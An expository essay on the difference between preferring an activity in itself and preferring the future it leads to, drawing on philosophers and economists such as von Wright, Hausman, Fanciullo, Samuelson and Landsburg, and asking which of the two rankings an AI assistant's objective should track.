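# Preferring an activity and preferring the future it leads to: which should an agent's objective follow?

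## Two things "I prefer A to B" can mean

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher. Economists use people's preferences to explain and predict their choices, some philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied, and much research on artificial intelligence (AI) treats preferences as what a system should learn and act on. When a person ranks things she might do, though, it is often unclear what she is comparing. "She prefers A to B" can mean that she ranks activity A above activity B for what they are in themselves, or that she ranks the whole future she expects from choosing A above the one she expects from choosing B.

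An *intrinsic preference* is a ranking of activities by what they contain, regardless of their consequences. An *overall preference* is a ranking of options by everything the chooser expects to follow from choosing them, including the activity itself. People switch between the two meanings in conversation, mostly without harm, but the ambiguity causes problems when someone has to write a preference down as an objective for another agent.

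### A student's evening

A student with a free evening can scroll through her phone or study. Suppose scrolling is worth 6 to her in itself, because she enjoys it, and its later effects are worth −5, because she will sit an exam tomorrow badly prepared. Studying is worth 2 in itself, because the material is mildly interesting, and its later effects are worth 4.

| Option | Worth in itself | Worth of later effects | Overall worth |
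|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| Study | 2 | +4 | 6 |

Intrinsically she prefers scrolling, 6 to 2. Overall she prefers study, 6 to 1. She can say "I'd rather be scrolling" and "I'd rather study tonight" in one breath and contradict herself in neither. The numbers are only illustrative, but the relation between the columns is general:

**overall worth of an option = worth of the activity + expected worth of what follows**

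"Expected" has its statistical sense here: an average over the things that might follow, each weighted by how likely the student thinks it is. In symbols, for an option *a* and the possible sequels *f*:

O(a) = I(a) + Σ P(f | a) × W(f)

I(a) is the worth of the activity itself, P(f | a) is the probability she gives to sequel *f* if she chooses *a*, and W(f) is what that sequel is worth to her. The two rankings differ when the less valuable activity has better expected sequels, by enough to outweigh the difference between the activities. Scrolling is worth 4 more than study as an activity, but what follows study is worth 9 more, so study ranks higher overall. If what follows study were worth only 3 more, scrolling would rank first in both rankings.

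Her beliefs about the future enter through P, and P appears only in the second term. Suppose she hears a rumour that the exam is off. If the lecturer really has cancelled it, the later effects of both options fall to zero. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the exam going ahead. Scrolling is then worth 6 − 5p overall, study is worth 2 + 4p, and study comes out ahead only while *p* is above 4/9. If the rumour brings her down to 0.3, scrolling wins by 4.5 to 3.2. Nothing she cares about has changed, and her intrinsic ranking is still 6 to 2. An observer who saw her study on Monday and scroll on Tuesday might well conclude that her tastes had shifted, when all that had shifted was a forecast. (She can be wrong about the first term as well, for instance by misremembering how scrolling feels after the first hour. But that is an error about the activity, and no news about the exam will correct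 it.)

The second term matters much more in some choices than in others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) contrasts choosing between two pieces of candy with choosing a higher education. The candy choice may rest only on preferring a world in which one eats this piece to a world in which one eats that one. The education choice depends on what the chooser believes each course will bring about and how she evaluates those results. With candy, the second term is close to zero for both options, so the two rankings agree and the distinction is unnecessary. Many preferences that look like tastes for a thing are closer to the education case. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she plans to heat a room, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

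### Preference, utility and revealed preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that A simply is better than B. It is comparative because it always relates two items, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to one at a time. Both rankings of the student's evening fit this definition, which is partly why the word alone doesn't show which one is meant. Daniel Hausman's *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) adds "total", meaning that the ranking takes in everything the person finds relevant to the choice. This report uses "overall" in that sense, but Hausman uses it for a narrower, everyday evaluation that other considerations, such as moral commitments, can outweigh.

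*Utility* is a number that represents a preference, so A gets a higher number than B exactly when the person prefers A to B. Earlier economists used the word for a quantity of pleasure and assumed that people prefer whatever gives them more of it. In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure this quantity accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Since then, economists have started from the ranking and used the number only to record it. The student's 6 therefore does not have to mean six units of fun.

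If utilities only rank options, then 20 and 2 describe her intrinsic ranking of the two activities as well as 6 and 2 do. But with 20 in place of 6, scrolling comes to 15 overall and beats study. So the formula's addition makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps mean something and the activity and what follows it can be measured in the same unit. The encyclopedia notes that adding partial evaluations requires strong assumptions about their independence. Adding the two terms is therefore a simplification, which the next section examines.

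*Revealed preference* is a preference defined by, or inferred from, what someone chooses. The idea goes back to 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from a set of options that includes Y. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the approach is attractive because it offers a way to derive what people prefer, and even a number for how much they prefer it, directly from what they choose. Economists and philosophers still argue over whether a choice *is* the preference or only evidence of one. On either view, if the student sits down to study, her choice reflects at best the sum of the two terms, and it doesn't show that she finds scrolling three times as attractive in itself.

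### Three distinctions that look similar

The distinction between *stated* and *revealed* preference concerns evidence, though people often confuse it with the distinction between intrinsic and overall preference. Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Choice data*, give the usual definitions. Researchers get revealed preferences by observing behaviour in real markets (through supermarket scanner records, for example) and stated preferences by asking about hypothetical situations. *Revealed versus Stated Preferences* (Alberini, 2019) concludes from work on the value of reducing risks to life and on energy-saving technology that stated preference methods can fill some of the gaps in revealed preference methods. Both kinds of evidence can bear on both intrinsic and overall preference. If someone asks the student at lunch what she would rather do tonight, she may answer "scroll", meaning the activity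 itself, or "study", meaning the activity together with what it leads to. Her behaviour on an ordinary evening reflects her overall preference, but on an evening when she knows the exam is off and nothing else depends on her choice, it shows which activity she prefers in itself.

Measuring revealed rather than stated preferences therefore does not settle which ranking we have found. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of twenty AI models, has each model pick one of two questions and then answer it. Making the choice real is sensible, since what people say and what they choose diverge systematically, and the same may hold for AI systems. But a real choice between two tasks could still reflect either the tasks themselves or what the chooser expects to come of them. The same ambiguity may explain some of the divergence in humans. When the student says "study" at lunch and scrolls at nine,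 she may have been insincere or weak-willed, or she may have answered a question about her future at lunch and a question about two activities at nine.

This distinction is most easily confused with the one between *short-term* and *long-term* preferences, because in the student's case the activity happens tonight and everything else happens later. But an activity can last for years, and its consequences can come within minutes. Someone who would love to spend four years reading Greek, and does not care what comes of it, has an intrinsic preference that spans four years. Someone who swallows a bitter medicine because her throat will feel better in ten minutes is acting on consequences. Where the activity stops and its consequences begin depends on how one describes the activity, not on a fixed number of hours.

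"Short-term preference" can also mean a preference that does not last. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they interact with AI systems, warns that fitting a system to someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. This concerns *when* she holds a preference, and an overall preference can be as short-lived as an intrinsic one. Present bias, the extra weight people give to what happens now over everything later, is also different, because it shrinks the second term of the formula without removing it.

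*Wanting* is the pull towards doing something, while *liking* is the enjoyment of it. In *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited*, the blogger Yvain explains the two through reinforcement learning, in which rewards make an agent more likely to repeat what it did. Liking is how the reward feels, and wanting is how the motivation feels. Yvain acknowledges that formal research takes a different view and treats them as two systems with separate evolutionary designs. People usually like what they want, but not always. A beginning golfer who hits one good hole in ten may keep playing while hating most of the round, much as a gambler keeps pulling the lever. The example closest to the student is a man who browses Reddit for half an hour because fetching the book he is really enjoying would take ten seconds of effort.

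His choice to browse seems to follow neither his intrinsic preference nor his overall preference. He enjoys the book more, so the book wins on what the activity contains, and nothing in the story suggests that browsing has better consequences. Intrinsic preference also differs from liking, since a person can value an afternoon with a dying friend for what it is without enjoying it. Yvain concludes that talk of preferences and utility is not very useful in such cases. One commenter replied that this may be right as a description of behaviour, but that the future will turn out one way or another and we still have to form some idea of which way to make it go. That seems correct, and anyone who has to set an objective cannot avoid the question.

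Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, describe mistaken choices like this as a gap between revealed preferences and "normative" preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five factors that make such a gap more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future. Only the last directly concerns the student's two columns, but the others can lead her to choose against both of her rankings.

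### Two instructions in one sentence

Suppose the student has a software assistant designed to do what she prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe, and reject, the standard view that a system serves one person well by satisfying her preferences as far as possible. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the realisation of human preferences the machine's only objective. But at nine in the evening, "what she prefers" can mean two incompatible things. The assistant would line up more videos if it followed her intrinsic preference, but would mute the feed and open her notes if it followed her overall preference.

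Observing her behaviour does not settle which ranking the assistant should follow. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers a design in which the agent does whatever a person's behaviour reveals that she prefers. It grants that the data are accessible and the method well studied, but doubts that revealed preferences have any authority over what such an agent ought to do. A simpler problem comes first. If she scrolled on four evenings last week and studied on three, the assistant has seven choices, but someone still has to tell it whether they are evidence of how she ranks the activities or how she ranks the futures they lead to.

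In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell commits to the overall reading in its purest form. He defines human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each. Such preferences would be hard for a person to form. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum post summarising his book *Human Compatible*, describes the idea as a choice between films of one's possible lives, each played from start to finish. It objects that nobody could take in so many films, and that even a very powerful computer would have to simplify them, with no obvious place to begin.

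A designer who opts for overall preference must also decide whose beliefs fill in the formula's second term. Suppose the lecturer has cancelled the exam, and the assistant has read the email but the student has not. By her own forecast, she still prefers study, 6 to 1. If the assistant's information replaces hers and her values stay the same, she prefers scrolling, 6 to 2. Here the assistant should presumably tell her about the email, but often their forecasts will disagree and there will be no such email to settle the matter.

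## How philosophers have drawn the distinction

Philosophers have divided preferences into two kinds in several different ways. Each division resembles the distinction between ranking activities and ranking the futures they lead to, but none quite matches it.

### Claret and hock

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew one of the earliest distinctions of this kind in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), in a passage quoted in Fenrong Liu's *Changing for the Better* (2008). A man may prefer claret to hock (a red wine to a white one) because his doctor has told him that claret is better for his stomach. His reason is a judgement that one wine is better, and von Wright calls the preference *extrinsic*. If the man simply likes claret more, von Wright calls the preference *intrinsic*. He denies that the liking is a reason for the preference, presumably because the two are the same thing.

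Von Wright's distinction depends on the grounds of a preference, and these need not lie in the future. They do in the doctor's example, where the stomach ache comes after the wine, so the advice resembles the "later effects" column of the student's evening. But on Liu's restatement, a preference is extrinsic whenever a person prefers one thing because it is better in some explicit respect. Someone who prefers claret because it is more skilfully made therefore has an extrinsic preference, even though he expects nothing to come of the skill and is ranking the wines by their own qualities.

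Von Wright's distinction also differs from the formula because it sorts single preferences, each with its own ground. A man with a weak stomach who loves hock has an intrinsic preference for hock and an extrinsic preference for claret. Neither preference is a ranking of whole evenings, which would have to weigh the pleasure against the indigestion. His extrinsic preference corresponds only to the formula's second term, while an overall preference corresponds to the sum.

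Von Wright's system covered only intrinsic preferences held on a single occasion. He deliberately left out reasons for preferences and changes in them, which Liu later took up. He also thought it obvious that people have intrinsic preferences between things even when they have no choice to make between them.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy words the distinction in a way that is easier to apply. An intrinsic preference does not depend on the person's other preferences, while an extrinsic one is derived from other preferences with the help of beliefs. This suggests testing a preference by changing the belief and seeing whether the preference disappears. The encyclopedia discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, in which a rich man who grew up poor has an aversion to luxury goods. If he avoids them because he thinks that buying them will ruin him,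 learning that he is rich should end the aversion. But the aversion may have become a trait that no longer depends on that belief, in which case he can agree that he is rich and still dislike luxury. He may not know when this change happened, and an observer would see him avoid the same goods either way.

### One aspect or all of them

Philosophers also divide preferences by how much they take into account. Someone choosing a design for a building can rank the candidates separately by cost, looks, sustainability and fire safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls each of these rankings a *partial preference* and the ranking that combines them a *total preference*. Philosophers often treat partial preferences as reasons. Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Quantified preference logic*, imagine someone who would rather dine with Barack Obama alone than with Obama and Mitt Romney together.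 Dinner with both would be livelier, but dinner with Obama alone would offer a better chance to influence policy, which matters more to this diner.

One of the diner's reasons concerns the dinner itself and the other concerns what might come of it, so the partial rankings happen to match the two terms of the formula. They don't match in the building case, because looks and fire safety are both aspects of the finished building. A person could divide her reasons in many other ways, so activity and future are just one pair of aspects that a total preference might combine.

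In their 1986 chapter *Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker*, the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause studied how a person gets from the partial rankings to the total one, treating the person's aspects as if they were voters. The difficulty appears when the student has a third option, online poker, which she enjoys less than scrolling and which will lose her money as well as marks.

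| Option | Worth in itself | Worth of later effects |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 6 | −5 |
| Poker | 4 | −7 |
| Study | 2 | +4 |

If we ignore the sizes of the numbers, we have only the order in each column. A very cautious student ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well in every aspect. She can put scrolling above poker, but she cannot compare study with either of them, so she still can't answer the question she started with. A more permissive student counts one option as at least as good as another if it is strictly better in even one aspect. She can compare every pair, but study ties with both scrolling and poker while scrolling ranks above poker, which is inconsistent.

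Counting how many aspects favour each option can also produce inconsistent rankings. A hierarchical rule, under which the most important aspect decides and the next one only breaks ties, always produces a complete and consistent ranking. But if the student puts later effects first, she will give up any amount of pleasure for the smallest gain in marks.

Steedman and Krause showed that no rule escapes. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the four conditions involved, which come from Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. With aspects in place of voters, they are:

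- The rule gives an answer whatever the partial rankings happen to be.
- If every aspect favours X over Y, so does the total ranking.
- The total ranking of X and Y depends only on how the aspects rank those two, and not on where some third option stands.
- No single aspect dictates the total ranking.

No rule can meet all four conditions and always produce an overall ranking that is complete and transitive (transitive means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). A person can therefore rank her options completely and transitively under every aspect and still have no orderly way to combine those rankings.

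The two-term formula avoids this because it uses the sizes of the gaps as well as the order, so it puts poker last, at −3. But that works only if an activity and its future are independent, and it is hard to say whether they are.

Some authors deny that total preferences come from partial ones. They think people construct a total preference when asked for it, influenced by the wording and the setting, and often supply the partial rankings afterwards as rationalisations. Robert Nozick held something close to this, that a person who weighs reasons is also deciding how much each should weigh. If that is true of the student, her 6 and her 1 do not already exist for an assistant to discover. The view seems plausible for choices people rarely face, such as a career or an operation, but less so for a kind of evening she has had hundreds of times.

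### Jill's glass of water

Near the start of *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Daniel Hausman gives two sentences about a woman called Jill, which James Fanciullo quotes in *On Sense and Preference*. In the first, Jill drinks water with dinner "despite preferring to drink wine", because she has promised her husband that she will stay sober. In the second, she drinks water because she prefers to, though she would have preferred wine if she hadn't made the promise. Both sentences are natural English and describe the same dinner, but they give different accounts of what Jill prefers.

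Hausman explains this with his two senses of "preference". The first sentence uses *overall* preference, which covers most of what matters to Jill but not the promise. The second uses *total* preference, which also covers the promise.

Fanciullo agrees that there are two senses but finds the explanation incomplete, because it doesn't specify which of the things that matter "overall" preference leaves out, or what it is for something to matter to Jill. He addresses the second point first, proposing that something matters to her in a choice if it would satisfy or frustrate one of her desires or aversions. The wine matters because she wants it and because she is averse to breaking her word. If she had neither attitude and no other desire were at stake, she would be indifferent.

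He then borrows a distinction from the philosopher Chris Heathwood. A *genuine* desire involves being attracted to something or excited by it, while a *behavioural* desire is only a disposition to get it. People who loathe the thought of visiting the dentist but go anyway have a behavioural desire to go and a genuine desire to stay away. A *genuine preference* is based only on a person's genuine desires and aversions, while a *behavioural preference* is based on everything that moves her to act. On these definitions, Jill genuinely prefers wine but behaviourally prefers water.

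This assumes that preferences are built out of desires, and some philosophers think the reverse. Fanciullo replies that a person can desire something when there is nothing to compare it with, but cannot prefer it. She can also want a glass of water now and want to catch a flight later without preferring either, until she learns that fetching the water will make her miss the plane. He adds a counting argument from John Pollock. If pairwise preferences were the basic attitude, a mind would need more of them than there are particles in the universe, whereas some 600 facts about desires could serve the same purpose. The counting argument is the most persuasive of these, though it supports any compact way of storing values, not just desires. Little depends on who is right, since Fanciullo allows that a reader can accept the two senses and reject his account of where they come from.

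Fanciullo applies the distinction to welfare economics, which judges policies by how well off they leave people. The revealed-preference approach claims that people choose what they most prefer and that they are better off when they get what they prefer. Together, these claims would let economists infer people's welfare from their choices. Fanciullo argues that the two claims are plausible only if "prefer" means something different in each.

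By definition, people always choose what they most prefer in the behavioural sense. But satisfying such a preference need not do them any good. Someone who would rather be tortured for ten minutes than for twenty is not made better off by the ten minutes. And someone who does not know that a delicious meal is on offer has no behavioural preference for it, though she might well be better off with it. Genuine preference concerns what attracts a person more. Getting it plausibly does make her better off, at least in that respect, but people do not always choose it. Every day they get out of bed for early meetings that do not attract them at all.

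Some economists look instead to *latent* preferences, those a person would act on if she were perfectly rational. Fanciullo thinks this repeats the mistake, because a perfectly rational person might still prefer to suffer some harm in another's place, and satisfying that preference might not benefit her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that nobody can tie preference strongly to both welfare and choice, because people's choices reflect their concern for others, for justice and for tradition as well as for their own lives.

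On Fanciullo's account, a person benefits when her genuine preference *seems* to her to be satisfied. This means that she gains nothing if she wants someone else's life to go well and it does without her ever hearing of it, while a man whom everyone deceives into thinking that he has a loving family does gain something. Fanciullo accepts this and says only that the man is better off to some extent. He also says that when someone prefers an addictive drug to sobriety, taking it plausibly improves her welfare at the time, "considered in isolation". So we can learn from someone's genuine preference how well a moment goes for her without learning whether she should want the life it leads to.

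Fanciullo also claims his distinction explains what is attractive in two rival views. Hausman would let economists treat choices as evidence of welfare when people are well informed, exercise good judgement and choose in their own interest. Fanciullo thinks choosing in one's own interest means acting on one's genuine desires and aversions, so people who meet these conditions choose what they most genuinely prefer. The economist Robert Sugden holds that opportunity itself is what matters for people. Fanciullo objects that a person could have every opportunity and sleep through her whole life, and that it is hard to believe her life goes as well as one with the same opportunities and a great deal of satisfaction. He thinks opportunity is valuable as a means, but he suggests economists might still measure access to things like health, work and hobbies, because people misreport their genuine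 preferences and their choices are an even worse guide to those preferences.

He goes too far in describing the connection between choice and genuine preference as too weak even for choices to be evidence of preferences. On his own reading of Hausman, informed and careful people who choose in their own interest choose what they genuinely prefer, so their choices are evidence in those conditions. How often those conditions hold is a factual question, and a few examples about dentists are not enough to settle it.

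### Where the pairs come apart

What Hausman's total preference adds to his overall preference need not be a later consequence. Suppose that Jill's husband is abroad and will never find out if she drinks the wine, and that one glass will do her no harm. Her promise still counts against the wine in her total ranking, even though nothing bad will follow from drinking it. It is therefore wrong to treat Fanciullo's genuine preference as a ranking of activities and his behavioural preference as a ranking of futures.

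The broken promise belongs most naturally in the formula's first term, because drinking the wine *is* breaking the promise. Suppose the taste is worth 5 to her, the breach −8 and a glass of water 0. Drinking the wine is then worth −3 as an activity, so water ranks higher both intrinsically and overall, however much she longs for the wine.

In the opposite case, a person desires a consequence. A student may long to be a doctor, though that is ten years away, and her desire is as real as any desire for a glass of wine. If the thought of passing the exam excites her enough, she may genuinely prefer to study tonight even though she would enjoy scrolling more.

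This is a problem for the dentist example. Most people who go to the dentist are also averse to toothache, and that aversion is genuine, not merely behavioural. If a genuine preference takes in all the relevant genuine desires and aversions, it includes the aversion to toothache, which may well outweigh the aversion to the drill. Many patients would then genuinely prefer to go. The example works as Fanciullo intends if the patient feels nothing about her teeth and goes out of duty, or if we consider only the hour in the chair. But considering only that hour means ranking activities apart from their consequences, which is a different distinction from his. Similarly, if the thought of breaking her word repels Jill, she may genuinely prefer water after all.

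The table applies the same two cases to each pair. The last row is the distinction drawn for the student's evening.

| Pair | What separates the two kinds | Jill's promise | A longed-for result years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic and extrinsic (von Wright) | Whether a judgement of betterness is the reason | A reason, so extrinsic | Longing for it is intrinsic; preferring the means to it is extrinsic |
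| Partial and total (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) | One aspect or all of them | One aspect | Another aspect |
| Overall and total (Hausman) | Most of what matters or everything | Counts only in total | Probably counts in both |
| Genuine and behavioural (Fanciullo) | Felt attraction or any motive | Counts only in behavioural, unless breaking it repels her | Counts in both |
| Intrinsic and overall (activities and futures) | The activity alone or the activity and what follows | Counts in both | Counts only in overall |

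### Can an activity be separated from its future?

The last row assumes that an activity has a worth of its own, which stays the same whatever comes of it. Philosophers have reasons to doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" as ways of describing one kind of value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, distinguish the two. They call a thing's value *intrinsic*, in G. E. Moore's sense, if it depends on the thing's internal properties, and *final* if the thing is valuable as an end and not for the sake of something else. They argue that final value can depend on a thing's relations to other things. For example, someone might treasure her grandmother's ring as an end but care nothing for an identical ring in a shop.

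A runner may value her cold morning runs for their own sake, but only because they prepare her for a marathon. Without the marathon, the same runs would just be unpleasant. Yet she doesn't value them only as a means, since she would refuse a pill that made her equally fit.

A defender of the formula can fairly reply that part of the link between the mornings and the race is causal, since training makes the runner more likely to finish, and P(f | a) already covers that. This reply does not help when the *same* sequel is worth more after one activity than after another. For example, finishing the marathon may mean more to the runner if she has trained for it than if she gets round on natural talent. Moore called such wholes *organic unities*, meaning that they can be worth more or less than the sum of their parts.

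| | She finishes | She does not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Trains | 12 | 1 |
| Sleeps in | 6 | 3 |

Each number is the value of an activity and what follows it, taken together. Training is better than sleeping in by 6 if she is going to finish, and worse by 2 if she is not. The table therefore doesn't give a single value for training in itself, compared with sleeping in.

Valuing the activity and the outcome separately can reverse the runner's choice. Suppose she has a 70 per cent chance of finishing if she trains and a 10 per cent chance if she sleeps in. If each activity and outcome are valued together as a package, training is worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 1 = 8.7 and sleeping in is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.3, so she should train. Now suppose someone measures the parts separately. He correctly finds that, without a finish, training is worth 1 and sleeping in is worth 3, and that finishing adds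 3 if she sleeps in. Adding these values gives 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 for training and 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.3 for sleeping in, so he advises her to sleep in. His mistake is to assume that finishing adds the same value either way, when it adds 11 if she trains.

A more general formula avoids the mistake:

O(a) = Σ P(f | a) × V(a, f)

V(a, f) is the worth of activity *a* together with sequel *f*. The two-term formula is the special case in which V(a, f) = I(a) + W(f) for every activity and sequel. This holds exactly when the difference in worth between any two activities is the same whichever sequel follows both.

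In *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972), von Wright calls a preference between two states *holistic* when it holds between any two possible worlds that differ only in those states. The runner has no holistic preference between training and sleep, because which she prefers depends on what else is true. Von Wright stresses that holistic preferences do not rank all states in a single order from best to worst, and he blames much confusion on the failure to notice this.

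A related problem arises for activities that people value as processes, such as restoring a boat or learning a difficult piece of music. Adding up the value of each hour ignores the order of the hours, which can matter. According to the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people prefer a sequence that improves to one that declines for some goods. For example, a month of practice that starts badly and ends well may be worth more to a pianist than the same hours in reverse.

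Expectations can also change what an activity is worth in itself. Suppose that guilt about the exam spoils the student's scrolling, so that it is worth 6 − 2*p* in itself, where *p* is again the probability she gives to the exam going ahead. News about the exam then changes both terms of the formula, not just the second. Scrolling is now worth 6 − 7*p* overall and study is still worth 2 + 4*p*, so study is better when *p* is above 4/11, compared with 4/9 without the guilt. Someone who measured her enjoyment of scrolling on a guilt-free evening would overestimate it for the night before an exam.

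None of this affects overall preference, which depends only on the combined worth of an activity and the future it leads to. Whether there is also an intrinsic ranking depends on the pair of activities. If the gap between them is the same whatever future follows, the two-term formula is exact. Guilt cuts the gap between scrolling and study from 4 to 2 when the exam is certain, so one fixed number for scrolling will sometimes give the wrong total. The student still has an intrinsic ranking, because scrolling stays ahead as an activity. The runner has no intrinsic ranking, because she ranks training above sleep if she is going to finish and below it if she is not. She can't say which she prefers "in itself" without knowing whether she will finish.

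## What each side of the revealed preference dispute is claiming

Paul Samuelson wanted economists to predict what people buy without asking what goes on in their heads. When he proposed what became revealed preference theory in 1938, the leading economic models already used rankings instead of quantities of pleasure, but he thought a ranking in someone's mind was just as hard to observe. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that he wanted to remove "the last vestiges of utility analysis" and get the same predictions from restrictions on observable choices alone.

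His main restriction is that if a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she never buys the second when she could afford the first. Suppose she has £10 a week for fruit. In the first week apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys two apples and four pears. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys four apples and two pears. Each week the other basket would have cost only £8, so she passed up that basket plus £2 of extra fruit. If she prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking can explain both purchases, and an economist can work this out from her receipts.

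Samuelson's rule compares baskets two at a time, so it does not rule out cycles in which a shopper picks A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a restriction that excludes these cycles, and showed that someone whose purchases obey it buys exactly as if she were maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases. Revealed preference was meant to do without utility, but these results gave economists a way to calculate it. Economists now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict others.

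Beck distinguishes this research programme from two claims that people often attach to it. The first is about evidence, and holds that economists should consider only what people choose, ignoring what they say and what psychologists and neuroscientists find. The second is about what preferences are. It holds that saying someone prefers X to Y means only that she would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available, and that "preference" doesn't refer to a state of mind behind the choice. An economist can use Afriat's method and reject both claims, treating purchases as one kind of evidence among many about what a shopper thinks.

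The claim about what preferences are applies only within economics. In Beck's example, an economist who accepts it can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and be describing her state of mind, though at work she uses "prefer" to describe a pattern of choices. This does no harm as long as she keeps the two uses apart. Samuelson drew a similar boundary when he warned that nothing in his 1938 paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by exposing confusion in the older theory (quoted in Edelman 2021, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*).

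### The two inferences

An example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, which Beck discusses, shows how the two sides come to answer different questions. A woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers its taste to that of tea. The next day she has an important meeting, and she drinks tea because she thinks coffee would make her more nervous. A defender of revealed preference reasons about the second day as follows:

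1. She could have had coffee, and she knew it.
2. She had tea.
3. Of the options people believe they have, they take the one they rank highest when they count everything that matters to them.
4. So she ranked tea above coffee that day.

Step 3 counts everything that matters to her, so the conclusion is about overall preference. She ranked a morning of tea and steady nerves above a morning of coffee and shaky ones. A critic starts from the same cup of tea:

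1. She had tea.
2. She likes coffee better.
3. So her choice misreports what she prefers.

This conclusion follows only if her choice was meant to show which drink she prefers in itself. Suppose coffee is worth 3 to her as a drink and tea 2, but coffee would make her nervous at the meeting, which is worth −4 to her. Coffee is then worth −1 overall and tea 2. The defender is right that she ranked tea first overall, and the critic is right that she prefers coffee as a drink. They disagree only if one of them assumes the other uses "prefer" in the same sense he does.

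Followers of the economist Murray Rothbard state the defender's inference more carefully than most. The Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference* argues that a man who spends an hour at a concert instead of a movie shows that he ranked the concert higher at that moment, among the options he had in mind. His choice doesn't show how he will rank them tomorrow. Rothbard thought it a serious error to assume that rankings stay constant, and his objection applies to the fruit example, since the shopper may have come to like pears less from one week to the next. The article adds that the inference is not a claim about what "preference" means.

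Stated this cautiously, the inference is hard to refute but of little use for prediction. To predict how the man will spend his next free evening, one has to assume that his ranking will last, an assumption Rothbard rejects.

### New Yorkers who would rather live elsewhere

In another post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* as Yvain, recounts from memory a passage by the economist Steven Landsburg. In a poll, two out of three New Yorkers said that, given the choice, they would rather live somewhere else. Landsburg observed that they all have the choice and that none of them has left. He concluded that two-thirds of New Yorkers lie to pollsters.

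Suppose one respondent says she would rather live in Vermont. Daily life is worth 7 to her there and 4 in New York. Her job and friends in New York add 6, while the worse job and fewer friends she would have in Vermont add only 1 after the cost of moving. New York totals 10 and Vermont 8, so she stays, as Landsburg would predict. If she took the pollster to be asking about daily life, she also told the truth.

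She could also have been telling the truth in another way. The words "given the choice" can lead people to ignore whatever keeps them where they are. If she was comparing New York with a Vermont where she kept her salary and her friends, she was reporting an overall preference. Her staying in New York is no evidence against that preference, because nobody has offered her that choice.

Alexander's answer relies on the difference between wanting and liking. Someone may like time with her family better than her iPhone and still work the overtime that pays for the phone. On this account, her statements about what she values are true but incomplete, and the overtime hijacks her preferences as much as it reveals them. Alexander himself loved every minute of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter because he could not make himself sit down to write. He also describes experiments on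 rats at the University of Michigan. When researchers disabled the circuit for liking, the rats ate as much as before but stopped licking their lips. When they disabled the circuit for wanting, the rats still seemed to enjoy the food but no longer made much effort to get it.

The rat experiments are good evidence that motivation and enjoyment can separate, but weak evidence that this is what keeps people in New York, where jobs and friends are a more obvious explanation. Step 3 of the defender's inference is false if the respondent stays because she cannot rouse herself to do what she ranks highest. If she stays because of her job, step 3 is sound and Landsburg has only misread the poll.

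A pollster could partly tell these apart by asking a second question: counting your job, your friends and the cost of moving, would you still rather live elsewhere? Respondents who say no never disagreed with Landsburg. Those who say yes but stay might lack motivation, as Alexander suggests, or wrongly believe that they can't leave. Some might also be lying, and Alexander himself allows that people may act selfishly and tell others a more flattering story, but the first poll alone can't show this.

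### Are people equally good at time management?

The economist Tyler Cowen made a similar argument about how people spend their time. Beeminder, a company that helps people keep to their goals, quotes him on its blog as writing, "All people are equally good at time management". In his view, people differ only in how readily they admit that they are doing what they want, and those who don't admit it keep up an illusion that they wish they were doing something else.

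A man spends a sunny Sunday on his tax return and says he wishes he were swimming. He ranks the tax return first overall, because he will owe a fine if he misses the deadline, but he ranks swimming first as an activity. Cowen is right that he is doing what he wants. The man is also correctly reporting his intrinsic preference when he says he would rather swim. The dispute is resolved because the two claims are about different rankings.

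The student who scrolls at nine o'clock and says she wishes she were studying is a harder case for both sides. On the numbers given earlier, she prefers scrolling as an activity, 6 to 2, but prefers studying overall, 6 to 1. She is complaining that she fails to do what she prefers overall, so we can't defend her sincerity by saying she was talking about the activity. If Cowen is right, those numbers are wrong and she ranked scrolling first overall. If she is right, she did something other than what she ranked first. Distinguishing the two senses of preference clarifies this disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

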